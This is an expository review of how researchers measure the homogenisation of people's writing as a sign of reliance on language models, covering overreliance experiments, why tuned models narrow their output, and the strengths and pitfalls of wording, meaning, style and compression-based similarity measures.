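# Homogenisation of written text as a measure of reliance on language models: methods and limits

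## What the measure is and why researchers want it

Homogenisation of text is an increase in the similarity of different people's texts, compared with what they would have written without some common influence. Here the influence is the large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text and then answers questions or continues a passage. If many people take wording or arguments from one model, their texts should become more like one another and more like the model's output. Software can compare thousands of texts in minutes, so researchers have begun to treat similarity as a possible sign of how much writers rely on the model.

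The older ways of measuring that dependence need a right answer, and an essay seldom has one.

### From wrong answers to essays

Most research on overreliance has developed around tasks where people choose an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement from a second list. A simulated AI gave advice that was designed to misidentify the ingredient a quarter of the time. The study measured overreliance as the percentage of these wrong answers that people agreed with. When the advice came with an ordinary explanation, people followed the wrong identification 64% of the time. Designs that made them pause or decide for themselves first reduced this to 48%. On the same questions, people without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of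 the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the wrong advice with an ordinary explanation.

A more recent experiment has the same basic design. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot secretly instructed to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. In their first study, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. Accuracy was 45.8% for people working alone. For people with access to the chatbot, accuracy was 71.0% when it answered correctly and 31.5% when it didn't.

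Both designs depend on a planted error and an answer key. Even then, agreement is a rough measure, because a person who would have made the same mistake unaided counts as having relied on the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe two refinements that compare a person's answers before and after the advice. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

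None of this carries over easily to an essay. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person working with a chatbot goes back and forth with it, so there is no single moment when they accept or reject its output. They may take the topic but reject a claim, or keep one sentence out of ten. Much of what people write also has no known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output ends up in the writing. This can be done with edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, or by comparing meaning sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph.

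That proposal requires a record of the writing session, but comparing writers with one another requires only the finished texts. This is much of the comparison's appeal to teachers and researchers who have many essays and no logs.

### Four terms and five writers

Four words tend to run together in this field, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

*Reliance* is how much a writer's text or reasoning depends on what a language model supplied. The term does not imply blame. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

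*Overreliance* is reliance that harms the writer's aims, for example when the writer accepts wrong advice or skips reasoning the task was meant to exercise. Decision research uses a narrower sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Research on writing needs the wider sense because a suggested opening paragraph is usually neither correct nor incorrect. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance (a failure of judgement in a particular instance) from overdependence (a lasting habit of letting the system do one's thinking), and either can occur without the other.

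*Adoption* is the measurable presence of a model's wording, structure or ideas in the finished text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measure adoption and reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has demonstrated harm. They consider adoption a concern when writers do not realise how much the model has shaped their text, when adoption defeats the purpose of the task, or when the text misstates what its author thinks.

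*Homogenisation* is a property of a group of users. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes it as reduced diversity across users' outputs, which may appear in claims, themes, examples or phrasing.

An invented case shows how the four differ. A city asks residents whether it should close Market Street to cars at weekends. A language model's answer, when asked for help, is yes, because shops would gain from foot traffic, the air would be cleaner, and the buses would run as before. The last point is wrong because the bus line runs down Market Street. Five residents reply to the city.

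| Writer | How the answer came about | Reliance | Adoption | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pastes the model's answer with light edits, bus claim included, though she takes that bus to work | High | High | Yes |
| Ben | Checks the point about shops, puts it in his own words and corrects the bus claim | Some | One idea, little wording | No |
| Chloe | Meant to complain about noise, drops it because the model left it out, and writes about parking | Some | None | Possibly |
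| Dev | Never opens the model; writes about shops and clean air, having read both points in the local paper | None | None | No |
| Ella | Never opens the model; writes about getting home from night shifts | None | None | No |

Dev and Chloe are hard cases for this measure. Dev's text resembles the model's answer but was not influenced by it. Chloe's text shows no sign of the model, even though she let it decide what was worth saying.

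The table has no column for homogenisation because no single row could show it. Finding it would require comparing these five answers with the five that the same people would have written if the model had not existed. If Ana would have defended her bus and Ben would have written about his children's safety, then the model has made the group's answers more alike. But if both would have repeated the local paper, as Dev did, the answers might look just as alike without any homogenisation. The *baseline* is the similarity to expect without the influence in question, and a similarity score means little until it is compared with one.

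### Two signals, and two kinds of prompt

Researchers can look for the model's influence in two places.

*Between-writer similarity* is how alike the texts of different people are. Researchers can measure it by comparing the texts in pairs, without seeing any model output. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) scored each essay by its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic.

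*Similarity to the suggestion* is how closely a person's text resembles the model output that the person saw. On Market Street it applies to Ana, Ben and Chloe. Welzel and Vincent built their study around this comparison, which comes closer to measuring adoption because it compares the text with its supposed source. Researchers can make the comparison only if someone kept the suggestion.

The two can vary independently. If the model had given Ana and Ben quite different answers and both had copied them faithfully, each text would closely match its suggestion, but the two texts would have little in common. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) therefore reports two numbers. It measures reliance as the fraction of characters in the final essay that the AI suggested, and distinctiveness by comparing each essay with other people's essays on the same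 topic. The reliance figure is a fairly strict measure of adoption, because a writer who takes an idea from the AI but types it out afresh would raise it only slightly.

Padmakumar and He use "prompt" for the ten essay questions they gave their writers, but they also describe "prompting" a model to summarise the essays. A *task prompt* is the question or assignment that the human writers receive, and a *model prompt* is the instruction that a person types to the language model. The difference matters for any claim about similarity because people who answer the same task prompt have a reason to write alike whether or not a model is involved, and they may type different model prompts and get different help.

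Comparing texts also takes a few tools. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words: "close the street to cars" contains three 3-grams, beginning with "close the street". Counting the n-grams that two texts share gives a measure of common wording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a model so that texts with related content lie close together. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

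cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 that they stand at right angles.

An *effect size* expresses how big a difference is. The common version, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, so a rise in similarity from 0.60 to 0.65 is an effect of 0.5 if the spread is 0.10. A difference is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time were there no real effect. Significance also depends on sample size, so a tiny effect can be significant in a large enough sample, and a sizeable one may not be significant in a small sample.

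### Where the idea came from

Before chatbots, phone keyboards suggested words in a row above the keys. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption twelve photographs each, for a total of 1,308 captions. The keyboard always offered three words for some captions, offered them only when its predictions were confident for others, and offered nothing for the rest. The researchers called a word predictable if the keyboard's model would have offered it before the writer typed the first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so all the captions could be compared on the same scale.

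Captions contained an average of 5.55 unpredictable words when suggestions were always visible, compared with 6.69 without suggestions. For example, people with suggestions wrote "man" where they might have written "hitter" or "baseball player". The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.68 to 1.60.

The number of predictable words rose by less, about 0.4 per caption, and the interval for that rise just included zero, so the clearest effect was the loss of unusual words. Arnold and colleagues conjecture that writers sometimes replaced an unusual word with a suggested one and sometimes skipped a word altogether. For example, a person about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and leaves out "green". Skipping resembles Chloe's case on a smaller scale, because the suggestion changes the text without leaving any sign in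 it. The study measured how close captions were to the keyboard's predictions, which is an early form of measuring similarity to the suggestion. It did not measure whether different people's captions grew more alike.

The concern with groups also comes from economic theory. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that sameness can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the next candidate on the same list, with the same mistakes,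 whereas its own ranking would have added an independent judgement.

They prove that two firms can each do better by using the same algorithm, whatever the other does, even though together they would hire better people if both used human evaluators. Under two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that has this effect. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

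Although that model does not concern text, writing researchers took from it the idea that a tool can help each user and still harm the group. Padmakumar and He cite it when they describe writing assistants as introducing a monoculture. The analogy is loose, since essays do not compete for one pool of candidates, and whether sameness is bad at all is still disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against settling the question with a quick comparison to agriculture. It does grant that several algorithms have an informational advantage over a single one that is only as good as each of them.

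### The inference to be tested

Taken together, these strands make it tempting to infer from the similarity of texts that their writers depended on the model. Public discussion often treats similarity and dependence together. The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026) opens with a student accepting a suggested email phrase without thinking, and soon describes the result as prose indistinguishable from everyone else's.

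To infer reliance on a language model from similar texts, researchers must show that the texts are more alike than a fair baseline would predict. They must also show that the model caused the resemblance, rather than the task prompt, a shared newspaper or the conventions of the genre, and that the resemblance comes from something the writers took from the model. To infer overreliance, they must show as well that taking it harmed what the writers were trying to do, which similarity scores don't measure.

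People less often state the converse, that writers whose texts differ thought for themselves, but a teacher might act on it. Chloe's answer about parking would count as her own thinking by that test.

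## Why a shared model can make different writers' texts alike

Suppose many residents ask the same language model about closing Market Street. The model will make their replies more alike only if it gives different people similar suggestions, people accept some of them, and some of the similarity remains after they edit. Researchers know most about the first step, which they can study without human writers by putting one question to a model many times.

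### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, and the answers tend to differ more when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly.

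Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question coincide. For a choice among fixed options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

If a model opens its Market Street answer with shops 50% of the time, clean air 30% and noise 20%, then C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so two residents would get the same opening 38% of the time. If the split were 90%, 8% and 2%, they would get the same opening 82% of the time. Whole essays almost never match exactly, so for longer texts a similarity score replaces the exact match.

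Language models' answers to some questions vary very little. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 are known. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Each of these answers is fine on its own, and a person who asks only once cannot notice the pattern.

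Adding randomness can make a model's texts less alike, but it also introduces errors. The temperature setting, t, controls this randomness by raising each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. Values above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance, and many of those tokens are wrong. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At the ordinary setting, both of their sample stories featured a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one story featured a Dr. Amari and her sister, while the other featured Dr. Amelia again and then broke down into fragments of computer code.

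### Why tuning narrows the choice

A newly trained model, called a base model, has learned to predict a very large and varied collection of text, and the probabilities it assigns roughly reflect that variety. Developers then tune it to be useful. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers. In preference tuning, raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

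Preference tuning rewards a model for high-scoring answers but doesn't directly reward it for matching the range of human answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a model could achieve the best possible score by putting all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. A number, β, sets the strength of the penalty, with smaller values making it weaker.

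Slocum and colleagues worked out where this training would end if it succeeded completely. When a share p of raters prefers answer y to the alternative, the tuned model's probability for y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × p^(1/β),

where π_ref(y) is the probability before tuning. Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer about shops and 20% prefer one about noise, and the model was equally likely to give either. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the four-to-one majority to the tenth power. The tuned model would then write about shops roughly a million times for every time it wrote about noise. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example is at the mild end. It describes an ideal end point, however, and real models keep more variety than that.

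Raters' preference for familiar text adds to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer, meaning the one a base model gave a higher probability, more helpful. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or opening paragraphs, this preference breaks the tie.

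Human feedback is only part of the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of tuning. They drew 16 answers to each question across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. In the version built to reason step by step, supervised fine-tuning on answers from two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference tuning removed another 4%. In a version tuned on a broader mix of answers, the same two stages removed 38% and 23%. Both versions ended with a little over a third of the original diversity.

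The answers converged in meaning while their wording stayed varied. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A teacher who looked only for shared phrases could miss this resemblance. Developers have a reason to accept the narrower range of meaning, because a judging model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

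Still, narrow output is not inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues compared four tuned models with people's answers to opinion surveys, and three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the people did. Further training on human answers brought all four close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people. Users can also recover some variety through prompting. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did.

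### The argument-collapse study

For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays by contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates, and 448 longer essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums. They put the same questions to five models from different companies and gathered 23,381 essays in all. They used another model to extract each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, then to identify which of them substantially overlapped. On a sample of main arguments, its overlap labels matched each human annotator's 93% of the time.

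An argument counted as unique if no other argument in its group, human or model, overlapped with it in the same debate.

| Share that was unique | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons under the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons under the same main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

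One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated text in favour of keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made that case. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays that varied as widely as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model, so some models matched or beat the human writers by that measure. But each model recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together recovered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several contributors shared but only 67.8% of those that one person had made alone. Around half of what each model wrote overlapped with nothing in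 the human essays, but each debate had only about five human contributors, so other people may hold those views.

In another condition, closer to how a person with an opinion might use a chatbot, the model received a contributor's main argument, tone and an anonymous biography, and wrote the essay on that person's behalf. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of the supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% when people wrote for themselves. Giving the model one's own opinion helps, but it may still supply the same reasons it gives other people.

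The 3.4% figure compares one representative argument per model, chosen from repeated answers, so it leaves out the rarer arguments that an individual user might receive. The human figure may also be unusually high, since editors invited the contributors and had good reason to choose people who disagree. A class of students might repeat one another far more. Memorisation of the debates is a less likely explanation for the gap, which also appeared in six recent *Boston Review* forums, most of them too new for three of the five models to have seen in training. In those forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments.

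The study also gives some support to the preference-tuning explanation. Two reward models, trained on human preferences to score answers, rated human-written essays with shared arguments above those with unique ones in 74.7% and 67.0% of the debates where both occurred.

### Different products, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, used standard creativity tasks to test whether using different models restores variety when one model repeats itself. The tasks ask for unusual uses of a common object, such as a fork; a chain of words, each suggested by the one before; and ten words as unrelated as possible. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), compares 102 people with seven models from different makers. The measure is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), so lower numbers mean more similar answers.

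| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. The gap between the groups narrowed but remained when the researchers compared only one-word answers, so sentence style alone does not explain it. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising $200 for the best score, raised their distance on the first task to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that Wenger suspects training data is the cause, since most companies use much the same internet text.

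Newer models may give even more similar responses. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models of similar age from different providers. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 questions from real users, taken from the study behind the "Artificial Hivemind" claim, which other researchers have since reassessed, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

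The direction of the trend looks reliable, because it was downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different models representing each provider. Its size is less certain, since each model answered each question only once and Patel and colleagues leave a check on answer length to future work. Length can matter. In Wenger and Kenett's preprint, a request that produced wordier lists also made the models look slightly more alike.

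By contrast, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found that the variety of claims in models' answers rose substantially across about three years of model releases. The study gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics and counted the distinct factual claims in the answers. Every model still produced less varied claims than a simple web search. Both results can be true, because a model may draw on more facts when people word their requests differently, while its usual answer to one fixed question moves closer to its competitors'.

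### From similar suggestions to similar texts

The remaining steps depend on the writers. When Ben reworded the model's point about shops, he removed the shared phrasing but kept the shared idea. If he had deleted the point, he would have removed both.

A simplified calculation shows how the steps combine. Let C be the chance that the model suggests the same main idea to two writers, and a the chance that a writer accepts the idea and still has it in the finished text. If the writers decide independently, the chance that their texts share an idea because of the model is

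C × a².

In one class, the students all ask the model for an unusual argument. They keep the suggested idea 90% of the time, but the suggestions match for only 10% of pairs of students, so about 8% of pairs share an idea that came from the model. In another class, students keep the idea half the time and the suggestions match for 90% of pairs, so about 23% of pairs share an idea from the model. The second class relies less on the model, but nearly three times as many of its pairs share an idea from it. Measuring each essay's similarity to the suggestion its writer received would rank the classes correctly, because that similarity depends on how often students keep the suggestion (a) and not on how often suggestions match (C).

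If Ana uses one company's chatbot and Ben another's, their texts can still converge, because the two models may produce similar text. A researcher who compares only the users of these two products might find no difference between the groups and wrongly conclude that neither product had any effect. The comparison has to include people who wrote without a model.

Even then, a text may make the models' most common argument without having been influenced by them. In the *New York Times* debates, when models were given only the question, 77% of their main arguments overlapped with one that a human contributor had made. The newspaper ended the series in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so the two people who made the models' argument about cleanliness had, like Dev, thought of it without them.

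## Comparing two texts by wording and by meaning

Two residents can make the same point in different words, or use nearly the same words to make opposite points. Software that compares wording treats these cases differently from software that compares meaning, so the choice of measure can decide whether a researcher finds that writers have grown more alike. Three more invented replies about Market Street are short enough to compare by hand:

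- Fay: "Close Market Street to cars at weekends."
- Gus: "Open Market Street to cars at weekends."
- Hana: "Ban traffic from Market Street on Saturdays and Sundays."

Fay and Gus disagree in almost identical words. Fay and Hana agree, but the only words they share are "Market" and "Street".

### Measures of wording

*Jaccard similarity* compares the sets of different words in two texts and ignores their order. If A and B are the two sets, it is

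J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in at least one. Fay and Gus share six words out of eight, and Fay and Hana share two out of fourteen.

*ROUGE-L* takes order into account. It uses the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words and the texts have m and n words,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

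For Fay and Gus, the list is "Market Street to cars at weekends", so L is 6 and the score is 12/14. For Fay and Hana, L is 2 and the score is 4/16.

*BLEU*, which its inventors designed for checking machine translations, looks for shared runs of one to four words. Let pₙ be the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. Then

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The factor b penalises a text for being shorter than the one it is compared with. If the text has c words and the other has a larger number, r, then b is e^(1 − r/c). Otherwise b is 1. For Gus against Fay, the four shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. Hana and Fay have no run of three words in common, so the shares for runs of three and four words are zero, which makes the whole score zero. Many programs add a small amount to each count to avoid this.

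Two further measures join all the texts into one and look for repetition. The *n-gram diversity score* adds up the proportion of n-grams that are different from one another, for runs of one to four words:

NGD = Σ (different n-grams ÷ all n-grams), for n = 1 to 4.

The maximum is 4, and a higher score means more variety.

| Measure | Fay and Gus: same words, opposite views | Fay and Hana: same view, different words |
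|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0 |
| N-gram diversity (higher is less alike) | 2.58 | 3.81 |

All four measures rank the people who disagree as more alike. If a language model had given Hana her idea in Fay's words, these scores would barely show it.

The *compression ratio* is the size of the joined text divided by its size after a program such as gzip compresses it. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. The method is fast enough for very large collections. However, gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English, so it may miss a phrase shared by two essays that are far apart in the joined text. Both joined-text measures also count repetition within a single essay, so a writer who repeats a phrase can make a group look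 more uniform without resembling anyone else in it.

### Measures of meaning

*BERTScore* replaces exact matches with approximate ones. A language model gives every word an embedding that depends on its context, and the software pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. For texts x and y, it computes

R = average over the words in x of their highest cosine with any word in y,

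P = average over the words in y of their highest cosine with any word in x,

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R).

Fay's "cars" can now match Hana's "traffic", and "weekends" can match "Saturdays". But "close" and "open" may match well too, because opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

A *sentence embedding* represents a whole text as a single vector, often the average of its word embeddings. Developers train the embedding model on pairs of related texts, bringing their embeddings closer together and pushing those of unrelated texts apart. The score for two texts is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

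How an embedding model measures similarity depends on the pairs of texts it was trained on. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that a model trained to put paraphrases close together won't necessarily put a question near its correct answer. Embedding models also have a maximum input length. If the software cuts off whatever exceeds it, a comparison of two long essays may cover only their openings.

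A good sentence embedding should place Hana's text near Fay's, but it may place Gus's there too. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, point out that general-purpose embedding models are trained mainly on matching and search tasks that favour texts on the same topic. Responses to the same task prompt already share a topic, so Qiu and colleagues also embed each sentence separately and look for its best match in the other text, much as BERTScore does with words.

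### Measures of style

Style embeddings use the same cosine formula, but the model behind them has learned to recognise authors. During training, developers show it a text together with another by the same author and one by somebody else. A common training rule gives the model a penalty of

max(0, cos(a, d) − cos(a, s) + m),

where a is the embedding of the starting text, s is that of the same author's other text, d is that of the different author's text, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the same author's texts are closer together by at least m. If authors each keep to one subject, the model can succeed by recognising subjects, so developers try to find different authors who write about the same thing.

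Measures of style and meaning can give quite different results for the same essays. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With a style embedding, the averages were 0.348 and 0.089, so the language models' essays were much closer to one another in style.

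The near-tie in meaning is weaker evidence because the averages include pairs of essays that answer different questions. The difference in questions probably accounts for most of the distance. If so, the models could still have repeated the same arguments in their answers to each question, as they did in the *New York Times* debates.

### Why a raw cosine is hard to read

With some embedding models, a cosine of 0.8 is an ordinary score. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used models with people's ratings of 1,379 pairs of sentences. The six models ranked the pairs about equally well, but the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 in one model had an average human rating of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairs with a cosine near 0.8 in another averaged 0.19. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above,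 but the share with a cosine that high ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the model.

Cosine scores fall in a narrow range when a model's embeddings share a large component. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a text-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two unrelated texts, whose specific vectors are at right angles to each other, have a cosine of 9/10, or 0.90. If the specific vectors instead have a cosine of 0.5, the texts' cosine is 9.5/10, or 0.95, so a large difference in content changes the score by only 0.05.

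The average cosine between randomly paired texts varies widely from model to model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found an average of 0.924 for random pairs of Reddit comments with DeBERTa, a language model that was not trained to compare sentences. The average was 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, both of which were trained to compare sentences. A score of 0.6 would therefore be far below average for DeBERTa and far above average for mpnet.

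Similarity scores need a baseline, even when they come from a sensible model. When Welzel and Vincent compared people's answers with an AI suggestion those people had never seen, the average cosine similarity was 0.642 and the Jaccard similarity was 0.093.

One remedy is to convert cosine scores into predicted human ratings. Tacheny did this by fitting a rising curve for each model. On new sentence pairs from the same benchmark, this reduced the average gap between scores and ratings from as much as 0.36 to less than 0.04. The conversion worked less well on two other datasets, where raters had followed different instructions. It also has almost no effect on differences in how the models rank sentence pairs by similarity. Any two of the six models ranked two pairs in opposite orders 8% to 15% of the time.

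Another remedy is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the result to a standard length, but this can make the comparison worse. Liu and Shu applied it to 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers had received an idea from an AI. Under all three embedding models, the stories with an AI idea were more alike than the others before the correction and less alike after it. Their embeddings had been close to the overall average, so the subtraction left short vectors, and rescaling magnified the noise in them.

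#### Choosing an embedding model

Many embedding models are available, and researchers have no standard for choosing among them. A researcher who tries several and reports the most striking result could find homogenisation by chance. To avoid this, Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, named seven embedding models and four word-based measures before analysing their data, then looked at the pattern across all eleven.

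The choice of embedding model can affect how well a measure works. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built collections of Wikipedia sentences with a known number of topics. The average distance between sentences tracked the number of topics poorly with two embedding models for meaning and reasonably well with another. With an embedding model for style, none of their measures tracked variety of meaning.

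Large differences are more likely to hold when the embedding model changes. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared pairs of answers from the same language model with pairs from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's by 0.200 with one embedding model, 0.143 with another, and 0.141 by Jaccard similarity on runs of four characters. The difference was in the same direction in all 13 languages under every measure, so its direction is reasonably secure, but its size is meaningful only in relation to the measure used.

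#### What goes into the score

Qiu and colleagues used 500 pairs of chatbot answers to find out which properties of a text affect the cosine. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The cosine correlated at about 0.64 with shared wording and matching sentences, and at 0.53 to 0.54 with similar grammar. A single score therefore reflects both what a text says and how its sentences are built. Layout hardly mattered, with correlations of 0.14 for the use of lists and −0.02 for headings.

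Topic is harder to separate from meaning. Liu and Shu studied Reddit comments around the time of 30 major political events. Comments from different discussions became more alike in the week of the event and the week after, but comments within the same discussion did not. The effect was gone by the sixth week. People had started talking about the same news, and cosine similarity rose although nothing suggested they had begun to write or think alike.

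### How length distorts the comparison

Long texts repeat common words more than short ones do, so a measure of repetition can mistake length for sameness. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, tested this on summaries of 500 news articles by six language models from around 2023. They scored each collection at full length, then cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article. These are some of the compression ratios, where a higher number means more repetition:

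| Texts | Average length in words | At full length | Cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of each article | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Summaries by people | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Summaries by GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Summaries by Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| Summaries by StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

At full length, the articles look more repetitive than their own first three sentences, but the two scores are almost equal once the texts are truncated. GPT-4's summaries appear more varied than the articles before truncation and slightly less varied after it. StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, is the most repetitive model at full length, but Llama-2 is the most repetitive after truncation.

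Shaib and colleagues call cutting texts to the same length a crude solution, because it removes any repetition near the end of a text and adding a source of shorter texts means recalculating every score. They recommend always reporting length, along with the compression ratio, BLEU between texts and a count of long phrases that recur across texts, which overlap less with one another than most measures do. The researchers also compressed the sequence of grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, instead of the words. At full length, they found the most differences between human and machine writing this way. BERTScore was less useful because its averages didn't separate people from models. They fell between 0.66 and 0.70 for every source, both at full length and after cutting.

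The measures give more consistent results when the texts are already similar in length. Shaib and colleagues scored Padmakumar and He's essays, which averaged 370 to 375 words whether people wrote alone or with one of two language models. By all five measures, including BERTScore, the essays people wrote alone were the most varied.

Text length can also affect embedding similarity. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. Between the 10-word and 150-word versions, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths. Averaging over many words probably cancels out their specific parts and leaves the shared part. In the earlier example, halving the specific part would raise the cosine of two unrelated texts from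 0.90 to 0.97.

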